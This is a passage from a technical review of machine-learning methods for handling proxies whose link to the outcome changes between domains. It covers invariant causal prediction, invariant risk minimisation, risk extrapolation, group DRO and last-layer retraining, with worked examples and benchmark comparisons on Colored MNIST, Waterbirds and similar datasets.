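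For text, UNMASK has a language model write candidate patterns as short pieces of code that the software can run on every example. On a collection of online comments, these patterns found six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without using those annotations. Ranking single words by their association with the label found none. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method cannot find proxies such as topic or style, which simple rules cannot capture.

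*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labels, for models that rank images by how well the images match a search term. Software captions every image, then compares how often each element occurs among the top results and in the whole collection. The elements it found predicted which images a model ranked highly with an average AUROC of 0.93. For the search term "person", 14 of 15 significant associations had the same direction in a second collection of faces. The exception was smiling, which one model ranked down in the first collection and slightly up in the second. These results show that the method finds associations in the model, but not whether an association would mislead anyone in a new domain.

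### Several labelled domains

When each example's domain is known, the most direct way to detect features whose relation to the outcome changed between those domains is to fit the same regression in each domain and compare the size and sign of the coefficients. In the running example, the slope of the outcome on a single proxy is 0.8 in one domain and −0.8 in the other, and ten examples from each would almost always reveal the difference. Smaller changes take more data to detect. In Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable model, the slope of the outcome on its effect is 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other, and a standard test would need about 1,000 examples per domain for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

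*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) describes a formal test that compares the differences between slopes across domains with their sampling error. The test accepts a set of inputs if the slopes do not differ significantly, then keeps only the inputs that occur in every accepted set. Acceptance is weak evidence when the samples are small, because almost any set will pass. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) explains that more domains help because they add variation that separates causes from spurious predictors.

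Another common check is to hold out one domain at a time, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out domain. This can miss instability that comparing coefficients would catch. In the two training domains of Colored MNIST, for example, a rule that follows colour is 90% accurate in one and 80% in the other, while a rule that follows shape is 75% accurate in both. The colour rule therefore scores higher whichever domain is held out, even though only its accuracy changes between domains. About 200 labelled images from each domain would usually be enough to reveal that change.

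A more general test checks whether the domain still carries information about the outcome once the predictor's representation is known. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) lists several versions. One fits a model to the pooled data and tests whether the average residual (outcome minus prediction) differs between domains. Another also predicts the domain from the same inputs, multiplies the residuals from the two predictions, and tests whether the product averages to zero.

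Both tests would miss the reversal in the running example. Suppose the representation is the average proxy and the two domains are equally large. The positive and negative slopes cancel in the pooled data, so the fitted slope is zero and each residual equals the outcome, which has mean 0 in both domains. The product of residuals also averages zero, because the errors at high proxy values cancel those at low ones. Comparing the slopes in the two domains reveals the reversal.

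A test can also wrongly flag a stable relation as unstable. For example, if the outcome is the square of an input, a fitted straight line has slope 1 when the input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The slopes differ because the inputs cover different ranges, even though the relation is the same in both domains. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) compares several test designs for this problem. The design it chose wrongly rejected a stable set of inputs in 6.0% to 8.7% of trials, and the other designs did substantially worse.

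No comparison between source domains can reveal a proxy that behaves the same in all of them and changes only in the target domain.

### Unlabelled target data

Unlabelled target inputs can reveal that a proxy has reversed, because its relation to other input features usually changes too. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of the training images (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) but in only 30% of the test images (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90). A few dozen unlabelled test images would be enough to detect this difference, provided shape and colour can be read separately.

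But the 30% match rate between shape and colour does not show which feature changed. If colour is stable and still agrees with the label 85% of the time, the match rate is also 30% when shape's agreement with the label has dropped to 21.4%. Someone who trusts shape would therefore be right 75% of the time if shape is the stable feature, but only 21.4% of the time if colour is.

If shape and colour err independently, each at the same rate for both labels, they can match less than half the time only if exactly one of them is now wrong more often than right, but the match rate doesn't identify which one. Methods that try to make source and target inputs look alike face the same ambiguity. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), they often align backgrounds or colours instead of the causal features, and some do worse than ERM.

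Javidian recommends comparing residuals, or the likelihood of the outcomes, between source and target to check whether the outcome's relation to its Markov blanket has changed. Both calculations need target outcomes, but the problem Javidian sets out to solve has none, so the check is possible only after someone collects some.

### A few target labels

Labelling a few test images can show which feature to trust, even when thousands of unlabelled images cannot. In the Colored MNIST example, shape and colour conflict in 70% of the test images. Under the same assumptions about errors, the feature that still works is right in at least 95% of these conflicts, so the label of even one such image is strong evidence of which feature that is.

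Labels can also be used to test the predictor directly, without knowing which features it uses. Accuracy clearly below chance indicates that a proxy's correlation with the label has reversed, because a predictor that relied on a proxy falls only towards chance when the proxy's signal vanishes. In a task with two equally common classes, random guessing gets at most 1 of 10 answers right with a probability of 11/1,024, or about 1%. So if a predictor gets at least 9 of 10 randomly chosen target examples wrong, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

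A test with ten labels will still miss many reversals. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network, with a test accuracy of 17.1%, would get at most 1 of 10 right only 47% of the time. With 20 labels, a reasonable threshold is 4 or fewer correct answers. Coin flips would score that low 0.6% of the time, and this network 75% of the time. Distinguishing a predictor with 40% accuracy from coin flips would take about 250 labels.

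A test for below-chance accuracy needs a suitable definition of chance. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a guesser has a 35% probability of getting ten out of ten examples wrong, and that result is weak evidence of reliance on an unstable proxy. Accuracy can also fall below chance because the labels are coded differently, such as when a hospital codes "died" as 0 but the source data used 1.

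For numerical outcomes, the equivalent sign is a negative correlation between predictions and outcomes. In the running example, after a full reversal, this correlation is −0.89 at any reliance share above one half, and a sample of ten labelled patients would be enough to detect it about nine times in ten. At any share below one half, the correlation is +0.89. At a reliance share of α = 0.45, the predictor still ranks patients as well as the drivers alone would, but R² has fallen from 0.80 to 0.15, so one has to check the size of the errors as well as the sign of the correlation.

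## Learning from several domains

A few target labels can reveal a reversal, but only after the predictor has moved to its new setting. Data from several source domains can give an earlier warning, because a proxy that later reverses may already vary in strength among them. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with their cow example, in which 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% from another. Pasture is a good sign of a cow in both countries, but the difference shows that its link to the label is not fixed, which they take as a reason to discard pasture as a predictor.

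The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose there are two source domains that differ only in the proxy coefficient, which is a = 1.2 in one and a = 0.8 in the other. With many proxies, their average is 1.2G in the first domain and 0.8G in the second. A regression of the outcome on this average has a slope of about 0.83 in the first domain and 1.25 in the second, while a regression on G has a slope of 1 in both. Both proxy slopes are positive, so neither domain contains a reversal. A learner that accepts only relations with the same slope everywhere will still reject the proxies, and its R² in the target domain will be 0.8 whatever the proxy coefficient is there. With 100 proxies, about 30 examples per domain give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in slopes. These figures, and the later ones for the running example, are calculated from the model and do not come from the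 papers discussed here.

### Testing every set of inputs

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of inputs, it tests whether a regression of the outcome on that set has the same coefficients and error distribution in all domains. It selects the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

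The procedure assumes that the outcome's equation, including its noise, is the same in every domain. The set of direct causes then meets the condition, so a test at the 5% level accepts that set at least 95% of the time. When the test accepts it, every selected input is a direct cause, because the procedure selects only inputs that appear in every accepted set. This guarantee holds even if the domains are few or nearly identical, but the selection may then be empty.

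In the running example, the procedure selects no inputs, even with unlimited data. The two domains differ only in the proxies, so the outcome has the same distribution in both, and the empty set passes the test. No input can then belong to every accepted set. The procedure does correctly reject every set in which proxies stand in for a missing driver. If each driver also had a larger variance in the second domain, every set that lacked a driver would fail, and the procedure would select exactly the drivers. Someone who only wants predictions could instead use the accepted set with the lowest error, which would give the drivers in both cases.

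Each additional input doubles the number of sets, so four drivers and 100 proxies form about 2 × 10³¹, far too many to test. Peters and colleagues also offer a faster test, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across domains. For the average proxy in the running example, the mean error is zero in both domains and the variances are 1.10 and 1.23. Detecting the difference in variance takes about 2,700 examples per domain, roughly 100 times as many as comparing the slopes requires.

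Arjovsky and colleagues object that requiring equal error distributions across domains is too strict. In their model of a cause, an outcome and an effect, the outcome's noise has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A regression on the true cause therefore has different error variances in the two domains, and the procedure rejects it. They also consider the procedure poorly suited to images, because individual pixels do not cause a label.

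### Where the domains come from

All of these methods need a domain label for each example. Lin and colleagues describe two worlds in which colour and shape swap roles but the pooled data are the same, so no algorithm can recover the labels from the pooled data alone. With a single domain, invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. Dividing the data at random does not help, since the parts all have the same distribution.

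Peters and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if the analyst divides the data by a variable known not to be an effect of the outcome, for example because it precedes the outcome in time. If the outcome is length of hospital stay, patients could be divided by year of admission but not by the size of their bill, because a longer stay raises the bill. Among patients with small bills, even the very ill had short stays, so the relation between illness and length of stay would differ between the groups even though illness has the same effect on everyone. Choosing the split therefore requires causal knowledge that the data do not supply.

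### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains a representation instead of testing sets of inputs, so it can be used with images. It looks for a representation Φ for which a single final predictor w is the best choice in every source domain, and among those representations it picks the one with the lowest error:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every source domain e

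Here Rₑ is the average error in domain e, and w∘Φ means that w is applied to the output of Φ. With squared error, the condition means that a given value of the representation has the same expected outcome in every domain, though the noise around that expectation may vary.

This problem is hard to solve because each condition contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version lets Φ output the prediction itself and fixes w at 1. It then adds a penalty if multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would lower the error in some domain:

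minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + μ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, the average proxy overstates the signal by 20% in one domain and understates it by 20% in the other. Its predictions should shrink in the first domain and grow in the second, so the two slopes are 1.92 and −1.28. Both slopes are zero for a predictor that outputs G.

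Ridge regression is a useful test because it penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones, which led to a reliance share of 0.97 with 100 proxies and λ = 0.1. The table shows the effects of letting the proxies vary between two source domains and of adding the invariance penalty with μ = 1. Errors and penalties are averages over the two domains.

| Source domains | Training | Reliance share α | Source R² | Target R² after full reversal |
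|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | ridge | 0.97 | 0.80 | −2.23 |
| a = 1.2 and a = 0.8 | ridge | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| a = 1.2 and a = 0.8 | ridge and invariance penalty | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Even without the new penalty, a model relies less on a proxy whose coefficient varies between domains, because such a proxy predicts the pooled data less well. The penalty removes most of the remaining reliance.

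### When the practical penalty increases reliance

The practical penalty is much weaker than the condition it replaces, because it detects only mistakes that multiplying the predictions by a single number could correct. Kamath and colleagues show that this can make the method worse than ERM, using the two-bit version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label better than colour does. The losses below are half the mean squared error, calculated for unlimited data.

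| Predictor | Source, colour agrees 80% | Source, colour agrees 75% | Target, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM, penalty exactly zero | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Full IRM condition (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When shape and colour conflict, ERM predicts 0.45 in the direction of shape. The practical method predicts only 0.29, so it gives colour more influence than ERM does.

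More domains of the same kind would not help. For squared error, the penalty is zero when the average of prediction times outcome equals the average squared prediction. In this task, both averages change linearly with how often colour agrees with the label, so if they are equal in two domains, they are equal in all of them, including the one where colour's correlation with the label reverses. Kamath and colleagues show that the method returns the same predictor no matter how many domains one adds in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time.

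In the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger cue, an exact solution of the practical version does select shape. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on both tasks, the practical version clearly beat ERM on the original task but had about the same test loss as ERM on the task in the table.

A predictor that always outputs zero also has no penalty, since multiplying its output changes nothing. Kamath and colleagues show how a learner can end up with this predictor. With three source domains, the exact condition selects shape, but if sampling error moves the agreement rates by about half a percentage point or less, only the zero predictor satisfies it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results that look like this kind of collapse. On two versions of Colored MNIST, one way of training with the IRM penalty gave a loss of 0.69 on both the training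 and the test data, which is the loss from giving each class a probability of 50%. Such a predictor does no harm when colour reverses, but it is also useless. Another way of solving the same problem gave test losses of 0.69 and 0.47, compared with 0.58 and 0.24 for a model that ignored colour and 1.44 and 0.73 for ERM.

### How many domains are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, stability across the source domains implies stability everywhere if the domains are numerous and varied enough. For a representation made up of r independent weighted sums of d inputs, the theorem requires d − r + d/r domains. The running example with 100 proxies has 104 inputs, so a representation of four numbers would need 126 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

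In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a classification model with two kinds of features. Stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the average values of unstable features, given the label, differ between domains. They assume unlimited data from each domain. If there are more domains than unstable features, then under mild conditions every useful linear solution that meets the IRM condition ignores the unstable features. If there are only as many domains as unstable features, or fewer, and the unstable features change in sufficiently different ways, some solution that uses them meets the condition and has a lower source error than the best predictor that uses only stable features. IRM then selects that solution.

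In some cases the preferred solution uses only unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor can meet the condition and beat the best stable predictor in every source domain where the unstable features are informative enough. They expect this to be more likely when the unstable features far outnumber the domains, as they do in images.

In the running example, two domains are enough even for a block of 100 proxies, because all the proxies share one coefficient and the whole block can change in only one way. Any weighted sum of the proxies either contains the signal, with a strength that changes between domains, or contains only noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues' failure result does not apply here, because it requires each domain to change the features in a new direction.

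The protection disappears if the proxies change separately. Suppose that 50 of them have coefficients of 1.2 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, and the other 50 have 0.8 and then 1.2. The average of all 100 has a coefficient of 1 in both domains, so it looks stable. This does no harm if the drivers are known exactly, since the proxies then add nothing. But if the drivers give a noisy reading of G, the best source predictor relies mostly on the average, as calculated earlier, and this predictor meets the IRM condition. With an error variance of 0.1, its R² again falls to −1.84 if all the proxy coefficients become −1 in the target domain. A third source domain with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.7 would show that the average is unstable, because its coefficient there is 0.9.

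For a large block of proxies, the number of independent ways they change matters more than the number of proxies. For example, one new documentation policy may change every measure of note length together, while 100 separately maintained forms may each drift independently.

For nonlinear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new domain would likewise rule out some unstable solutions, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a counterexample, a representation that keeps only the stable features in a region close to the source data and keeps all features outside it. On the source data, the resulting predictor is almost identical to the best stable predictor, and its penalty is close to zero. With 100 unstable features and one choice of region, at most about 4 in a million source examples fall outside the region. In a target domain far enough away, nearly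 every example falls outside it, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, almost all its predictions are wrong.

This theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the penalty cannot rule it out, but it does not show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example also depends on domains that barely overlap. Their own analysis gives a less extreme reason for caution. Even infinitely many source domains do not guarantee stability elsewhere if the way domains vary can change outside the observed range.

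### Making the errors equal

Risk extrapolation compares the sizes of the errors instead of the slopes. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that future shifts resemble the differences among the source domains but may be much larger. If a predictor's error already differs between source domains, a larger shift in the same direction could make it far worse. Their simpler version therefore penalizes the variance of the errors:

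minimise Σₑ Rₑ + μ · variance of the errors R₁, R₂, …

By design, the penalty can raise the error in the easiest domain. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has 20% error in one source domain and 10% in the other, while the shape rule has 25% in both, so a large enough μ makes the shape rule preferable.

Minimising the error on the worst source domain does not have this effect, because the colour rule's worst error, 20%, is still below 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the source errors, so it protects against new mixtures of the source domains but not against changes that go beyond them.

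Equal errors do not always mean equal slopes, however. In the running example with a = 1.2 and a = 0.8, a predictor with reliance share α outputs (1 + 0.2α)G in one domain and (1 − 0.2α)G in the other. It overshoots in one by as much as it undershoots in the other, so apart from a little proxy noise, its mean squared error is 1 + 0.16α² in both. The variance of the error across domains is therefore zero for every α. If the analyst replaces the IRM penalty in the ridge example with a penalty on this variance, α stays at about 0.70, however large μ is.

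A third domain with a = 1 would break the tie, because the error there is 1. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues' theorem for linear models guarantees that equal errors lead to the true causal coefficients if the domains include three different interventions on each input. The error is quadratic in the value to which an intervention sets the input, so at most two values can give the same error by coincidence.

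Risk extrapolation also has trouble when noise differs between domains. If the outcome's noise had variance 1 in one hospital and 2 in another, a predictor that used only the drivers would have unequal errors, and the penalty would push it to do worse in the first hospital. Krueger and colleagues confirm that their method performs poorly in such cases and that IRM does better. Their method did better when the mix of inputs also changed between domains. They made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the frequency of classes, digits or shades of colour differed, and tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. At strong imbalances, IRM never beat random guessing, while risk extrapolation did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials. These success rates are low for someone who has to choose the settings without seeing the target domain.

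### Scores on Colored MNIST

The usual comparison on Colored MNIST includes both training methods. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75%.

| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst source domain | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Risk extrapolation (variance penalty) | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on pictures without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
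| Ceiling without colour | 75% | 75% |

Both methods come close to the result for pictures without colour after training on two source domains, neither of which contained a reversal. The methods differ by less than the ±2.5 points reported for IRM.

The settings, however, were chosen using data from the target domain. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the source and target domains, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRM settings, changed only the penalty, and marked the affected results as tuned on the test set. Kamath and colleagues also tested choosing a network without target data. They trained IRM networks on the original task with squared error, and the one that best met its training objective had a notably higher test loss than a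 constant guess. The scores therefore show that the penalties can lead to a predictor based on shape, but not that a user with only source data would find it.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite for comparing such methods under controlled conditions, and reported in 2020 that no method reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues then tested risk extrapolation on four DomainBed datasets, choosing settings on held-out source data. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) retested the same methods on three of those datasets: VLCS, which combines four photo collections; PACS, which covers photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; and OfficeHome, which shows 65 kinds of object in four styles. The scores are average accuracies in per cent, with each domain held out in turn.

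| Dataset | Comparison | ERM | IRM | Risk extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2020 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| VLCS | 2020 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| PACS | 2020 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome | 2020 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| VLCS | 2026 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| PACS | 2026 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| OfficeHome | 2026 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 |

The later scores are lower mainly because Behnam and Wang kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only the layers after it. As in the earlier results, no method consistently improves on ERM.

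The Colored MNIST row is the strongest evidence against the two penalties, because they were supposed to solve this task. Their advantage disappeared when their settings had to be chosen using source data, probably because ignoring colour lowers source accuracy from about 85% to 75%, so choosing the settings with the highest source accuracy favours penalties too weak to have much effect. The photo and drawing datasets are weaker evidence, because many such benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a proxy, and without one ERM loses little accuracy.

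### Choosing the kind of stability

Behnam and Wang's own method, published in October 2026, starts from the observation that different causal structures call for different kinds of stability. They distinguish three:

- If the outcome causes the inputs, the representation should have the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same outcome.
- If the inputs cause the outcome and hidden variables affect the inputs, the outcome should have the same distribution in every domain once the representation is known.
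- If a hidden variable affects both the outcome and some of the inputs, the representation should have the same overall distribution in every domain.

IRM and invariant causal prediction look for the middle kind. The new method does not require the analyst to choose a condition. During training, it measures how far the representation violates each one, using a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent. It gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation and adds the weighted violations to the prediction error as a penalty. This weighting assumes that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

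They tested it on a small Colored MNIST with 5,000 pictures from each domain and the same colour correlations as in the original.

| Method | Target accuracy, mean and standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|
| Behnam and Wang's method | 45.2% ± 10.0 |
| ERM | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| Risk extrapolation | 24.3% ± 12.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE | 10.3% ± 0.5 |

The new method's 18-point lead over ERM is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But its accuracy of 45.2% is still below the 50% expected from guessing, even though Behnam and Wang used target accuracy to choose the strength of the penalty. Their description of the task does not mention switching labels, as the original task did, so the highest achievable accuracy may be well above 75%.

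Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to its enforcing the wrong kind of stability. However, IRM and ERM differ by less than one standard error, and the explanation does not fit the task well. Digits and labels have the same distribution in both source domains, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly noted that methods based on the first condition could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM. CIRCE enforces that condition, which Behnam and Wang consider the right one, but its score is what a pure colour rule would get. They say that CIRCE's penalty could not overcome the colour shortcut within the training time used for all the methods. Training difficulties may also explain IRM's score, since it reached 66.9% in the original experiment.

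Other tests give the method more support. On simulated data with 2,000 examples, it identified the correct structure in 71.5% of runs with two source domains, 89% with three and 96.5% with four. On data based on published causal networks, it identified the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs. It also had the highest average accuracy on VLCS (78.7%), PACS (64.3%) and OfficeHome (59.6%), between 2 and 4 points above the next best method. But on PACS, none of the three conditions held exactly for any choice of held-out domain, so the selected structure was only the closest fit. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole image network and held out the photographs, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 95.0% for their method, 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

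## Using causal knowledge, group labels or target-domain data

Invariance methods need several labelled source domains. Someone who has only one can sometimes use other information instead, such as a causal graph, a record of each example's proxy value, or data from the target domain.

### Deleting inputs outside the Markov blanket

An analyst who knows the outcome's Markov blanket can delete every other input before training, which removes the proxies in the running example. With unlimited data this changes nothing, because least squares ignores the proxies anyway, but it matters in small samples. With four drivers, 100 proxies and 125 examples, least squares on all inputs had an expected target R² of −16.2. Without the proxies, the same formula gives an expected R² of 0.79 in both domains.

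Javidian proves a guarantee for this approach. It assumes that the distribution of the outcome given its blanket is the same in both domains. Let a predictor's excess error be its mean squared error minus that of the best predictor based on the blanket. Then

target excess error ≤ r · source excess error

where r is the highest ratio of target density to source density at any value of the blanket variables. If these variables have the same distribution in both domains, as in the running example, r is 1 and the two excess errors are equal. But r can easily be infinite. For a normally distributed input, that happens whenever its variance is larger in the target domain, and the inequality then promises nothing. A linear rule degrades more gently than this suggests. If the variance of an input with mean zero quadruples, the excess error from a slightly wrong coefficient on it also quadruples.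 In Javidian's simulations, stretching the target inputs by a factor of 1.5 raised the errors, and a factor of 2 made them large.

The guarantee does not cover a proxy that is an unstable effect of the outcome. In Colored MNIST, the label determines the colour, so colour is in the blanket along with shape, and the restriction keeps both. But the relation between the label and the blanket differs between the training and test domains. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates 0, the label is 1 with probability 0.35 in the pooled training data and 0.96 in the test domain.

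Javidian recommends using only the outcome's causes as predictors when its effects are unstable. In Colored MNIST this leaves shape, which predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. This approach also discards stable effects, which can be the best predictors available.

A causes-only rule also needs measurements of the causes. In the running example, its R² is 0.78 if the reading of G has an error variance of 0.1, 0.40 if the error variance is 4, and 0 if nobody measures the drivers. Measurement error also makes the blanket harder to find. Javidian suggests estimating an unknown blanket by testing which variables add information about the outcome in the source data. When the drivers are measured with error, the proxies add information, so with enough data such a test will keep them. The analyst then has to know from another source that the proxies are not causes.

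### Genes and signalling proteins

In the gene-network simulation, the blanket-restricted Gaussian bottleneck had an R² of 0.567. A method in the style of the invariant information bottleneck had an R² of 0.12, and a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a distribution conditional on its parents, had an R² of −0.10.

Javidian's real data are measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells. The source domain was 853 cells given one kind of stimulation, and the target domain was 913 cells treated with a chemical that directly activates an enzyme in the pathway. The methods predicted each of ten proteins in the target cells from the others.

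| Protein | R², Bayesian network | R², blanket-restricted Gaussian bottleneck | R², plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erk | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Raf | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| PKA | 0.00 | 0.46 | −1.48 |
| PIP3 | 0.14 | 0.34 | −0.81 |
| Plcg | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Akt | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| P38 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mek | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.60 |
| PIP2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Jnk | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

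For the last five proteins, the restricted bottleneck did not improve on the Bayesian network. Javidian suggests that local relations there may be simple enough for either method, and attributes the gains on the other proteins to better regularisation. Another explanation is that the Bayesian network predicted each protein from its causes alone. The two methods would then coincide for any protein without measured effects, such as Akt, P38 and Jnk on the usual map of this pathway. If that is right, most of the gain for Erk comes from using its effects as predictors, and a rule that used only causes would lose that gain.

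Restricting the inputs to the blanket did not always give accurate predictions. A neural version of the bottleneck, limited to the same blanket, had an R² of −4.67 for PKA. Every method scored below zero for Jnk, so the relation between Jnk and its blanket may have changed. Neither the protein test nor the gene-network test included an unrestricted version of the bottleneck for comparison.

### Training for the worst group

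Group labels require less theory. A group is a combination of an outcome label and a proxy value, such as waterbirds on land. Colored MNIST has four groups, and when colour reverses, the groups only change in size. The error in any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the error in the worst group. This suggests the objective

minimise the largest of the group errors R₁, R₂, …

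which goes by the name of group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Minimising the error in the worst source domain did not stop a network from relying on colour in Colored MNIST, but minimising it in the worst group should. The colour rule is wrong every time in the two groups where colour and label disagree, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in all four. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for the examples it will later classify. It also assumes that each group looks the same in the target domain as in the source.

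Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the group DRO objective alone achieves little with large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no training error in any group, which leaves almost nothing to improve. The method worked once they prevented the network from fitting every example, either with a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, first for ERM and then for group DRO. MultiNLI is a language inference dataset in which negation words often accompany contradictions.

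| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Comparisons within a row can exaggerate the gain, because the stronger settings made ERM worse. From the best ERM result to the best group DRO result, the gains are 26, 47 and 12 percentage points. Group DRO still generalizes less well for small groups. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training pictures. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in that group fell by 15.4 points between training and test data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group.

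### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

A simpler way to use group labels is to discard examples until all groups are the same size. This helped large networks on CelebA, but it wastes data. A balanced version of Waterbirds contains 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network with ERM on all the data, without group labels. They then discard its last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small balanced dataset, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

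Refitting the last layer can only work if the representation still contains the causal feature. To check this, the researchers trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on images without backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. In the running example, the representation would contain two numbers, the signal from the drivers and the average proxy, and the last layer would have a large α. Refitting that layer on data where the proxies are uninformative brings α back to 0.

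The network had first trained on a large general photo collection, where it may have learned about birds. But the researchers found similar results without this pretraining. They joined an easy picture of a 0 or 1 to a harder picture that determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the network had 0% accuracy on the worst group. But a new last layer could identify the harder picture from the representation with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. It could not do so reliably for cars and trucks, the pairing Shah and colleagues had used, unless at least a few training examples broke the correlation.

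Kirichenko and colleagues compare worst-group accuracies on four benchmarks. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the proxies are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| ERM on a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
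| Retrained last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO and needs group labels only for the validation data. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected when a predictor stops using a proxy that usually works.

Sometimes the network discards the causal feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

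### Missing and badly chosen groups

All these methods need examples that break the correlation. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed two of the four Waterbirds groups from training, so every remaining bird matched its background. They also tested on Spawrious, where the dogs appear against new backgrounds.

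| Method | Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Waterbirds, two groups missing | Spawrious, average of six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% | 64.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% | 68.3% |
| Retrained last layer | 89.7% | 48.2% | 67.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 84.4% | 79.7% | 82.9% |

With two groups missing, retraining the last layer hardly improved on ERM. The grey-background experiment suggests that the network could still recognise the birds but lacked balanced data for training the new layer.

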